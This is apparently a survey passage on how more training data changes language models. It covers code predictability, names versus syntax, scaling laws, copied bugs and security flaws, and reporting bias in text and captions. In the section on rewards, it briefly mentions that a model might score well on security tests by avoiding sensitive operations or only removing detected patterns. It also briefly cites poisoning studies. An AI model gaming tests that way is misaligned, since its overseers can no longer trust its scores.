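Early studies of code treat each whole name, keyword or symbol as a token. Java has about a hundred keywords, operators and punctuation marks, which recur on almost every line. Programmers invent most other tokens, and one large collection of Java projects contains 12.7 million distinct tokens. A simple model learns what it can about keywords and symbols from very little code, but keeps getting better at predicting names as its corpus grows.

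### More repetitive than English

In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) trained n-gram models on ten Java projects and on 3.8 million tokens of English. They tested each model on a held-out tenth of the lines. For English, the loss fell from about 10 bits per token for a model that ignores context to just under 8 bits with longer contexts. For Java, it fell to between 3 and 4 bits, and to under 2 in some cases. In both languages, using more than two or three preceding tokens helped very little.

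To check whether Java's simple grammar explained the difference, Hindle and colleagues trained a trigram model on each of ten projects and tested it on the other nine. The loss was always higher on the other projects than on the model's own, even though they all share the same grammar, so much of the predictability came from each project's own names and habits. When the researchers used their model to suggest the next token to programmers, about half of its correct suggestions were project-specific tokens rather than Java keywords.

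The comparison with English exaggerates the difference somewhat. A single software project is much more uniform than a collection of books and articles by many writers, so its held-out lines are easier to predict.

### Replacing names with placeholders

In *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, Allamanis and Sutton (2013) studied what a model learns as the amount of code grows. They collected 14,807 open-source Java projects from GitHub, with 352 million lines of code. As a rough quality filter, they kept only projects that at least one other user had forked, and they removed duplicates. They trained a trigram model on 1.1 billion tokens and tested it on projects it had not seen.

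The average loss was 4.9 bits per token, compared with about 6 bits in the earlier work by Hindle and colleagues. Perplexity therefore roughly halved, from 2^6 = 64 to 2^4.9 ≈ 30, though Allamanis and Sutton mistakenly describe this as an order-of-magnitude reduction.

On five test projects, the loss fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training lines. To find out what the model was still learning, Allamanis and Sutton separated the structure of the code from its names. They replaced every identifier (a name that a programmer has chosen) and every literal (a value written into the code, such as a number) with a placeholder. For example:

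if (count > 10) becomes if (IDENTIFIER > LITERAL)

They then trained a new trigram model on this text. It had to predict that a name came next, but not which name.

The new model's loss levelled off after about 100,000 lines (roughly 420,000 tokens, or about 0.04% of the training corpus). The original model was still improving after millions of lines, so its later gains must have come from names and literals.

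The structural curve flattened so early because there are few possible sequences to learn. About a hundred kinds of token form only about 10,000 possible pairs of preceding tokens, and Java's grammar rules out many of them. A few hundred thousand tokens are enough to estimate what usually follows the common pairs. By contrast, 12.7 million distinct tokens form over 10¹⁴ possible pairs, more than any corpus could cover.

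One line in a test project shows how much harder names are to predict than syntax. The structural model gave a 45.5% probability that an identifier would come next, a surprise of 1.1 bits. The full model gave the actual name, "doSubmit", a probability of about 1 in 7 million, or almost 23 bits.

### Which names get easier

Allamanis and Sutton next restored one category of name at a time, leaving placeholders for the others, and measured how much the loss rose. In Java, a method is a named operation, such as "println", a type is a kind of object, such as "String", and a variable is a named container for a value, such as "count".

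| Names restored | Extra loss per token | Effect of more training code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | about 0.2 bits | Little change |
| Types | about 0.5 bits | Little change |
| Variables | about 0.9 bits | Extra loss gradually shrinks |

Variable names were the hardest to predict overall, but they were the only kind of name that became notably easier to predict with more code. Allamanis and Sutton suggest that programmers reuse a small number of variable names very often, in particular contexts. A larger corpus would then give the model better estimates of when each one will appear. They also suggest that method names are relatively predictable because many appear in calls to existing libraries.

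The extra losses are averages over all tokens, including keywords and punctuation, so they depend on how common each type of name is as well as how hard it is to predict. The figure of 0.2 bits does not mean that the extra loss on a typical method name is only 0.2 bits.

Many names in a new project never appear in the training corpus. The average test project introduced about 56 new names per 1,000 lines. In *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020) counted over 11 million distinct words in a similar Java corpus. Of these, 83% occurred ten times or fewer, and over 40% of the distinct words in the test projects never occurred in the training projects. Java has far more rare words than English. In *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code*, Karampatsis and Sutton (2019) compared Java and English corpora of similar size, ignoring words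 that occurred fewer than three times. They found 6.5 million distinct words in the Java corpus and 0.8 million in the English.

A model with a fixed list of whole names cannot predict a name outside the list. Karampatsis and Sutton avoided this by splitting names into shorter pieces. Their program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, up to a set number of times. Common words such as "public" end up as one piece, while rare names remain split into several. The model can then build new names from familiar pieces. Current language models use similar methods.

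### What a trigram cannot learn

Allamanis and Sutton conclude that their structural model "has learned all that it can about syntax". That is true of a trigram model, but another kind of model might have learned more about Java's structure from the same corpus.

In the expression print(max(a, b)), the trigram model predicts the token after the first closing bracket from only the previous two tokens, "b" and ")". These don't show how many brackets are still open, which determines whether another closing bracket must follow. Scope, the part of a program in which a name is valid, is even harder, because whether a programmer can use the variable "total" on a given line may depend on a declaration 50 lines earlier. The early plateau therefore reflects the model's short context as well as the simplicity of Java's grammar.

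In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) used 6.2 million characters of code from the Linux operating system to compare an LSTM with an n-gram model that predicted each character from the 20 before it. They measured how much probability each model gave to a closing brace, the symbol that ends a block of code.

When the matching opening brace was within 20 characters, the LSTM predicted the closing brace only slightly better than the n-gram model. At greater distances, the probability the n-gram model gave the closing brace stayed near a constant baseline, because the opening brace was outside its context. The LSTM's advantage grew until the braces were about 60 characters apart, then slowly declined. Both models had trained on the same code, so the difference came from their design. The best LSTM's average loss was only about 6% lower than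 the n-gram model's, so average loss barely reflects this difference in ability.

Karpathy and colleagues also found individual components of the network that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks or how deeply a block was indented. Some tracked quotations of about 230 characters, although the network was trained on stretches of only 100 characters. It had apparently learned the pattern from short examples and extended it to longer ones.

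A better model can also make more data worthwhile. Karampatsis and Sutton compared an n-gram model with a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, using Java corpora of 16 million and 1.4 billion tokens. The n-gram model kept a cache, an extra set of counts from the new project. The network could also adapt, by training on each piece of the project after predicting it. The table shows the loss in bits per token. The network's results are for the middle of three vocabulary sizes.

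| Model | 16 million tokens | 1.4 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N-gram with cache | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Network, adapting to the project | 2.27 | 1.72 |
| Network, not adapting | 4.78 | 3.35 |

Training on about 90 times more code lowered the n-gram model's loss by 0.08 bits and the adapting network's loss by 0.55 bits. The n-gram model may have improved so little partly because its cache already supplied many of the project's names.

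Adapting the network to a project's own earlier code improved its predictions of the project's names more than training it on over a billion tokens of other people's code did. With the small corpus, adaptation lowered the loss by 2.51 bits. Without adaptation, training on the large corpus instead of the small one lowered it by only 1.43 bits.

### No plateau up to 128 billion tokens

Transformers trained on far more code have not reached a plateau either. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 billion to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 billion to 128 billion tokens of code from GitHub. They tested the models on private commercial code to reduce the risk that the training data included it. At every model size, the loss fell smoothly as the data grew. It was also generally lower than for natural-language models, although the two kinds of model were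 tested on different texts.

They fitted the 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the results:

L(N, D) = 0.219 + 534/N^0.485 + 76.1/D^0.298

The data exponent of about 0.30 is within the 0.28 to 0.37 range found for the 2022 text runs, so returns on code diminish at roughly the same rate as returns on prose. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.039, and going to a trillion, which is beyond the measured range, lowers it by another 0.020.

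Code still needed more tokens per parameter than prose. In the formula, the model-size exponent is 0.49, compared with 0.34 for the 2022 text runs, so the loss due to limited model size shrinks quickly as models grow, and limited data accounts for more of the remaining loss. With 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the size term is 0.023 and the data term is 0.040. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because code is so repetitive that a model has to train on a lot of it to encounter anything new.

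They checked the best balance with three larger runs that used the same amount of computing power.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The middle option was best, which agrees with the finding by Roberts and colleagues that smaller models and more tokens work better for code. But its loss was only about 1% lower than with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, so a developer who used that prose ratio for code would do only slightly worse. The difference is larger as a share of the loss above the floor, about 8% if the floor is 0.219.

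That floor is very uncertain. A more flexible formula fitted the same 117 runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and put the irreducible loss at almost zero. Luo and colleagues defend the near-zero estimate by pointing out that almost every passage of several thousand tokens occurs only once in a corpus, so the corpus contains only one continuation for it. This argument is weak because it shows that a model could memorise its training text, but the floor concerns new code, where a programmer could continue the same passage in several ways.

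Luo and colleagues also tried adding prose to the training mix. For a given number of code tokens, pure code gave the lowest loss in a model with 0.94 billion parameters. Prose appeared to help much smaller models when code was scarce, but the clearest example is an extrapolation from their formula to a model with 32 million parameters, far smaller than any they trained.

### Comparing programming languages

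The rate of improvement may also differ between programming languages. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained separate models on seven languages. For each language, they combined ten model sizes (0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters) with six amounts of data (2 to 64 billion tokens), for a total of 420 runs.

Python had the largest exponents for both model size and data, while Rust had notably smaller ones. Each doubling of model size or data therefore reduced the excess loss by a larger percentage on Python than on Rust. Yang and colleagues relate this to how strict the languages are. Python allows more variety, whereas a Rust program has to follow rigid rules and state many of its types explicitly, so they argue that a small model can learn Rust's patterns from relatively little code.

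They also ranked the languages by fitted irreducible loss, from lowest to highest:

C# < Java ≈ Rust < Go < TypeScript < JavaScript < Python

Strict languages are mostly near the low end, which fits the same explanation. However, there are several reasons to doubt the exact order.

A higher fitted floor tends to come with a larger exponent, as in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the 2022 runs. Python has the highest floor and the largest exponents, so this trade-off could explain part of its apparent difference from Rust.

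Java's position is particularly doubtful. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained models on 64 billion tokens of each language, repeated twice. Java had the highest loss of the seven, at 0.79 in the paper's table and 0.90 in its text, while Python's was 0.75. Java's floor could still be lower than Python's if much more of its loss were removable, but these measurements do not obviously support ranking its floor near the bottom.

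Average loss per token also depends on how a language divides its information among tokens. Suppose a short program has 10 tokens, each with a loss of 2 bits. If the same program in another language needs 10 extra punctuation marks with a loss of only 0.1 bits each, the average falls from 2 bits to 1.05, even though the whole program is slightly harder to predict, with a total loss of 21 bits instead of 20. Comparing the total loss on translations of the same program would avoid this problem.

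Karampatsis and Sutton warn against ranking languages by loss, because languages differ in their libraries, their typical uses and their share of names. In their own results, Python had the lowest loss of three languages when the network did not adapt to each project and the highest when it did, on the same test code. The best losses without adaptation were 3.04 bits for Python, 3.11 for C and 3.15 for Java. With adaptation, they were 2.52 for Python, 1.56 for C and 1.70 for Java.

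### The syntax errors that remain

A model can be very good at syntax on average and still write programs that do not run. If it makes a structural mistake on one token in 10,000, about one in ten of its 1,000-token programs will contain at least one.

Estimates of the share of errors in generated code that are syntactic vary widely. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), a survey, cites a comparison of seven models in which the share was under 10%. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), it was about a third. The studies define syntax errors differently, and neither figure measures how often a model makes them.

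Many of the other errors involve names. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found that undeclared names accounted for 20% to 26% of the problems in code from three models. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, also found undeclared variables and missing imports in code from all seven models they tested. An undeclared name can fit the few tokens around it, so a model can detect the mistake only by keeping track of the rest of the program.

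Besides more training code, access to a compiler, which checks a program and points out faulty lines, can reduce such errors. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* reports that giving models this access reduced syntax errors by about 75% and references to undefined names by about 87%.

The only clear saturation is therefore in how well a trigram model trained on Java predicts which kind of token follows the previous two. More code of the same kind will not improve that model's predictions of structure, but a model with a longer context can learn more from the same code. Predictions of names keep improving with more data, especially in networks that build names from pieces, though access to the project's own code can help even more. For transformers, total loss was still falling at 128 billion tokens, but neither set of scaling runs measured structure and names separately. Repeating the placeholder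 experiment with transformers would show whether their predictions of structure have levelled off too.

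## Bugs and security flaws learned from existing code

A program can have perfect syntax and correct names and still give wrong answers or let an attacker in. Published code contains many such programs. A model trained to predict code learns their mistakes too, because pretraining rewards it for matching what programmers wrote, whether or not the code works.

### Why more of the same code does not help

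If 5% of programmers open a certain kind of file in an unsafe way, the model with the lowest possible loss gives the unsafe version a probability of 5%. Chance would typically shift a model's estimate by about 2 percentage points with 100 training examples, and by about 0.2 points with 10,000. The larger corpus therefore brings the model closer to 5% rather than to zero. Developers can change that 5% only by changing the share of unsafe examples.

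How often a model reproduces a flaw also depends on how common the flaw is in existing code. Developers often set a model to favour the most likely tokens. This suppresses a mistake that 5% of programmers make, but if 90% of them make it, the model will make it almost every time.

A model can also use earlier code to estimate how careful the programmer is. Suppose careful programmers write 90% of all functions and get 1% of them wrong, while careless programmers write the rest and get 20% wrong. If a model cannot recognise bugs, its best estimate is that about 3% of functions contain one. If it can, and it has just recognised three buggy functions in a row, its best estimate for the next function is almost 20%, so predicting the code more accurately means producing more bugs.

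### Worse code after buggy examples

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues found this pattern in Codex, a family of models OpenAI trained on public Python code. They took 158 short programming problems with automatic tests and, for 30 of them, wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. Codex then attempted each of the 158 problems after seeing three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none.

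Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples, and the effect grew with model size. Telling the models to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues doubt that the buggy examples simply confused the models, because similar mistakes are common in the GitHub code they were trained on.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even as the difference between the two conditions grew. Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist or get worse with more data too, but they report a trend only for model size.

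A later experiment did not show the same sensitivity to examples. *SoK* (2025) describes a test using 200 functions with known security flaws, in which some models were given the flawed version and others the patched one. The models given patched code reproduced vulnerabilities no less often, possibly because patterns learned in training outweighed the example.

The best-known equivalent for prose is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. The questions invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

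That trend did not last. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla answered 43.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.5% for Gopher, a larger model trained on less text. Post-training with human feedback also helped, and OpenAI's InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. A large corpus contains corrections as well as misconceptions, so a model that predicts text better can also get better at telling them apart.

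### Bugs in the corpus and bugs in the output

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, looked for a direct link between the bugs in a corpus and the bugs that models write. They took 16,899 single-line bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with the fix a programmer later made, and searched for both versions in The Stack v2, a public collection of code used to train several open models. The collection contained neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%.

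Each model received the code before the line and wrote five continuations. The models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix, even when the corpus contained only the fix. They reproduced the bug most often when the corpus contained only the bug. StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters behaved much the same.

Average loss showed a similar effect. The 7-billion-parameter model had a lower loss on the fix than on the bug in 62% of pairs when the corpus contained only the fix, but in 44% when it contained only the bug. The effect depended on the type of mistake. For wrong operators, the models consistently favoured the fix, while for wrong numbers they tended to favour whichever version the corpus contained.

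This evidence has two weaknesses. Every test item is a place where a programmer made the mistake, so the bug is bound to look natural there. The bugs that appear in the corpus without their fixes had also survived unusually long, over 14,000 commits (saved changes to a project) on average, compared with about 6,000 for all the pairs, so they may be harder to spot for reasons unrelated to training.

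Some of these bugs are easy to remove from a corpus. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 are outdated copies, and that about 17% of the newer versions fix a bug. Updating those files would therefore correct known bugs in roughly 3% of the collection without adding any text.

### Code that works but is not secure

Security flaws are useful for studying whether models imitate flaws in existing code, because ordinary tests rarely catch them. A programmer can publish an insecure function that works correctly in normal use, and a model can copy it.

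Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, measured how this problem has changed between releases. They tested 32 models from seven families on 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The models each wrote 100 programs per task, 380,800 in total. The tasks come from *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark that covers 31 types of weakness. Each task calls for a single function that involves a security risk, without mentioning security. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to exploit the weakness.

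The functionality-security gap is the difference between two success rates:

gap(k) = P(at least one of k attempts works) − P(at least one of k attempts works and is secure)

Both probabilities are averages over the tasks. With one attempt, the gap is the share of programs that work but are insecure. If 80% of a model's programs work and 55% both work and are secure, the gap is 25 percentage points.

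Among the newest flagship models in the study, the gap for one attempt ranged from 13 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the change in each family's gap since the first release tested, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean a narrower gap, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Family and releases | Second release, 1 attempt | Third release, 1 attempt | Second release, 50 attempts | Third release, 50 attempts |
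| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google: Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | −6.5\* | −2.7 | −11.4\* | −10.7\* |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5\* | −17.5\* | −18.1\* | −14.8\* |
| Qwen: 3, 3 Coder, 3.5 | +0.5 | −5.0\* | +7.4\* | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek: V3, V3.2, V4 Pro | −1.1 | −9.4\* | −11.4\* | −16.0\* |
| Z.ai: GLM 4.5, 4.7, 5.2 | −1.4 | −4.6\* | +4.2\* | −7.7\* |
| Moonshot: Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.7 Code | +0.5 | −3.7\* | +3.6\* | no clear change |
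| MiniMax: M2.1, M2.5, M3 | +1.0 | −5.6\* | −0.2 | −8.5\* |

Every family narrowed its gap on at least one of the two measures, but none closed it. Progress was uneven. Three families had a wider gap at their second release when models got 50 attempts, and OpenAI's gap was narrowest at GPT-5.

The gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure can stay nearly the same even as models write secure, working code more often. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap only narrowed from about 31 points to 28, but the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%. Among working programs, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%. In all seven model families, the newest flagship wrote secure, working code more often than the first.

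Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, had reached a gloomier conclusion from the same benchmark. They tested four releases each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten attempts per task. In the last releases, the gap was 10 points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude and 25.2 for Llama. They call the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, at about 5 points, but that figure matches only the change from the first release to the second. Over all four releases, the gap in their results narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude, and only Llama had no significant change.

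The earlier paper took Llama's stagnation as a sign that openly released models were not improving. But Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax all narrowed their gaps, which contradicts that conclusion. The phrase "safer, but not safe" would describe the two studies together better than the earlier paper's title does.

### The flaws that persist

Both studies found two weaknesses in almost all the working code that models wrote for the relevant tasks. The first is log injection, in which a program writes a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add forged entries. The second is HTTP response splitting, in which an attacker uses line breaks in a web server's reply to control the rest of it. The main exception was GPT-5, which avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs, though GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain.

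The security company Veracode, in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, attributes log injection flaws to the difficulty of tracking a user's input through an application. That may be true of large projects, but it cannot explain failures in a single short function, where the secure version needs only one extra step: removing line breaks from the input. A more plausible explanation is that the models imitate programmers, who often skip this step, though nobody has counted how often this happens in the models' training data.

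Differences between programming languages also suggest that models follow common practice. In tasks that required checking a digital signature, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of the working Go programs did so insecurely, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library does not run unless the programmer names the signature algorithm, so nearly all Python code names it. In tasks that required loading YAML files, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure. None of the JavaScript ones were, because the JavaScript library is safe by default. A library's maintainers can therefore remove a flaw from generated code without changing the model.

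Imitation of existing code does not explain every flaw. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that was more vulnerable to inputs that use up a computer's resources. Earlier models solved the task with a plain text search, but the newer ones used a more powerful kind of pattern matching that an attacker can exploit. Cannavale and colleagues also attribute new memory errors in code from GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to its greater complexity. Several weakness types were tested on only one or two tasks, so these reversals may not hold more widely.

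Neither study isolates the effect of more data, since releases also differ in post-training and reasoning. DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 come closest to a controlled comparison because they have the same number of parameters and neither reasoned before answering. The gap at 50 attempts fell by 11.4 points from V3 to V3.2, which new training text, better post-training, or both could explain.

### Changing the share of flawed code

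A controlled experiment has to change the flawed code and keep everything else the same. Improta, Tufano and colleagues came close to this in *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), using 4.4 million Python functions from public projects. The automatic checker Semgrep flagged 4.98% of them for problems such as security holes, poor practice or useless code. The researchers trained one copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Coder on the full set, and another on the set without the flagged functions and a further 0.84% that had syntax errors. They then had both copies write the same 551,641 functions.

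| | Full training set | Cleaned training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training functions | 4.41 million | 4.16 million |
| Output that Semgrep flagged | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Output with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Problems solved on a standard coding test | 51% | 50% |

Removing about 6% of the data cut the share of flawed output by nearly two thirds, with no significant change in the number of problems solved. In the output of the model trained on all the data, the share of flagged functions was close to the share in the training data, as expected if the model imitates that data.

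The reported totals show that the more serious flaws fell less. Security issues fell by about 45% and correctness issues by about 32%, compared with over 70% for poor practice and maintainability. Improta and colleagues also used Semgrep both to choose the functions to remove and to grade the results, so the model may have learned to avoid the patterns that Semgrep detects while still making other mistakes. Some of the flaws were not copied from human habits. The model often left the brackets off a method call or wrote the same instructions in both branches of a condition, which programmers rarely do.

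Both copies had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, mostly code, before this experiment. The result therefore shows that later training on cleaner code can change the code a model writes, but it doesn't show how much filtering the original corpus would help. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) made a similar comparison with about 114,000 functions, but it used only five prompts, and most of the output was too broken to assess.

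*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023) reports that models wrote vulnerable code even when under 3% of their training examples contained deliberately inserted flaws. A small share of flawed examples can therefore matter, although these flaws came from targeted attacks rather than ordinary mistakes.

### Instructions, feedback and rewards

Asking a model for secure code is easier than retraining it, but the effects have been modest. In *Broken by Default* (2026), telling models to follow good security practice lowered the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8% across five models. Memory allocation mistakes remained about as common. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), models wrote their own warnings about possible weaknesses before writing the code. This reduced insecure output by 1.9% on average and by 12.4% for GPT-4o, but some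 smaller models produced slightly more insecure code.

Specific feedback was more reliable. Every model improved when Yan and colleagues gave it the results of an automatic security check and asked for a repair. Unlike a general instruction, a checker's report identifies the faulty line.

Training can also shift a model towards secure coding patterns that it has learned but rarely uses. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites prefix tuning, which steers a model by training a small set of additional numbers. This method raised the share of a 2.7-billion-parameter model's programs that were secure from 59% to 92%, though it may have reduced correctness. Reinforcement learning can reward security directly, unlike next-token prediction. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) applies such rewards to individual tokens, which suits flaws that depend on a single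 missing step.

High security scores after such training can be misleading. In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues question whether the gains reflect reasoning about security or only the removal of patterns that tests detect. *CWEval* raises the possibility that a model scores well on security by avoiding security-sensitive operations, while also doing well on unrelated coding tests. Running functional and security tests on the same program, as the two studies of successive releases did, exposes this, because a function that does nothing fails the functional test.

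## Information that writers leave out

Models copy bugs from their corpus, but they can also make errors because of what is missing from it. People rarely write down what their readers already know, so a corpus gives a systematically distorted picture of the world. Researchers call this reporting bias.

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured the gap between how often people write about things and how often those things happen, using counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, or 1.9 million with "inhaled" and "exhaled" included. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". People wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes.

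Gordon and Van Durme attribute this partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more. A writer might mention that a pencil is blue, but would seldom mention that one is yellow. People also prefer to write about things that interest them, such as murder, rather than ordinary things such as breathing.

### Why a larger sample keeps the distortion

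Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is over four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, so yellow accounts for about 19% of the phrases that use either colour. If 90% of the bananas people see were yellow, a program that estimated this share by counting those phrases would still put it at about 19%.

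| Phrases counted | Estimated share of yellow bananas | Typical sampling error | Error from reporting bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 19% | 4 points | 71 points |
| 10,000 | 19% | 0.4 points | 71 points |

As with copied bugs, more of the same text only brings a model's estimate closer to how often the text mentions something. A larger sample of the same kind of writing may include a rare fact that a smaller one missed, but it will understate the share of bananas that are yellow just as badly, because writers still seldom mention the color. A model can correct for this only if it does more than count phrases.

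### Colours: a gap that larger models narrowed

Early transformers mostly failed to overcome reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with statistics on how often people do various things in a lifetime. The models estimated the frequency of some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, better than word counts did. But they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did, and overall all three models' estimates were further from the real frequencies than word counts were. When a story began with a man getting a parking ticket, one version of GPT-2 continued it with "he was arrested".

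Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours, then compared the answers with text. In the digitised books, writers put a colour before the name of an object about 20% of the time if the object can be any colour, like a car, but only 6% of the time if it has one typical colour, like a carrot. For objects with one typical colour, counting phrases gave the right colour 44% of the time, and the best language model gave it 43% of the time. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits a model's understanding of language.

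Results from larger models soon contradicted the part of this conclusion about colours. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, with five worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy on objects with one typical colour rose from 20% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 82% for the largest, and from 53% to 81% across three sizes of PaLM. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to people's judgements, while their match with phrase counts levelled off or fell.

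Models in the same family generally train on the same text, so the improvement probably came from size rather than extra data. The text must have contained enough information about colours, which the smaller models failed to extract. That information may come from indirect clues. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do break. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model might learn that "most bananas" introduces a typical colour, while a passing mention of a banana often doesn't. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) notes that web pages also contain code that specifies the colours of drawings. Nobody has shown which of these clues the models used.

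Even people cannot always work out from indirect clues what others leave unsaid. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research showing that blind people's beliefs about animal colours reflect the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

A model can also answer correctly while its next-word predictions remain biased. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that a question calls for the best answer, whereas next-word probabilities reflect how people write. The same model could continue a story with a murder and, when asked, correctly reply that breathing is more common than murder.

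By 2025, tests with pictures were finding almost the opposite error, in which models seem to rely on what is normal even when the picture shows something else. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that models including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted features in altered pictures, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. Adding the brand's name to the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored only 31% on questions about pictures that contradict common sense. The comparison with colours is loose, because people do write down how many stripes a logo has.

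### What captions leave out

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, learn largely from captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that people writing captions routinely omit four kinds of information:

- **Spatial relations.** A person describing a photo will usually write "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" gives one animal undue importance, and it is unclear whose left the writer means.
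- **Counts.** "Six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats", and few readers care about the exact number.
- **Negation.** Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog without a special reason.
- **Time.** If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to add that the ball will fall afterwards. Other events before or after the photo may be unknown to the writer.

Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of about 2 billion captioned web images, for words such as "left of", "not" and "before". They read samples of the matches to exclude phrases such as "jeans under $25", where "under" doesn't describe a position. They estimate that 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation, 0.1% use negation, 0.2% describe an order in time and 1.7% give a count. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

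They also tested models on each skill by asking them to choose the right caption or number for a picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. OpenCLIP trained only on LAION, while Molmo's training data included captions from people its developers had asked to mention counts and positions. The last four in the table are closed models from 2024.

| Model | Spatial | Negation | Counting | Time |
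| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 50.0 |
| Largest OpenCLIP | 28.4 | 12.7 | 59.0 | 52.0 |
| Best Molmo | 87.6 | 41.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 22.2 | 90.9 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0 | 49.0 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 83.5 |

People scored an estimated 100% on every test. OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". For a picture of a red car, it would favour the caption "a car that is not red", because "red" matches the picture.

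Rarity may not fully explain OpenCLIP's failures. Even 0.1% of 2 billion captions is about 2 million examples, and a small language model improved on one grammatical construction after seeing only about 30 targeted sentences. The training method is another likely cause. OpenCLIP learns to match each image in a batch with its caption, and the words "cat" and "dog" are usually enough to do that. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this lets a model ignore words such as "left of" even when they appear in captions.

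### Little gain from more captions

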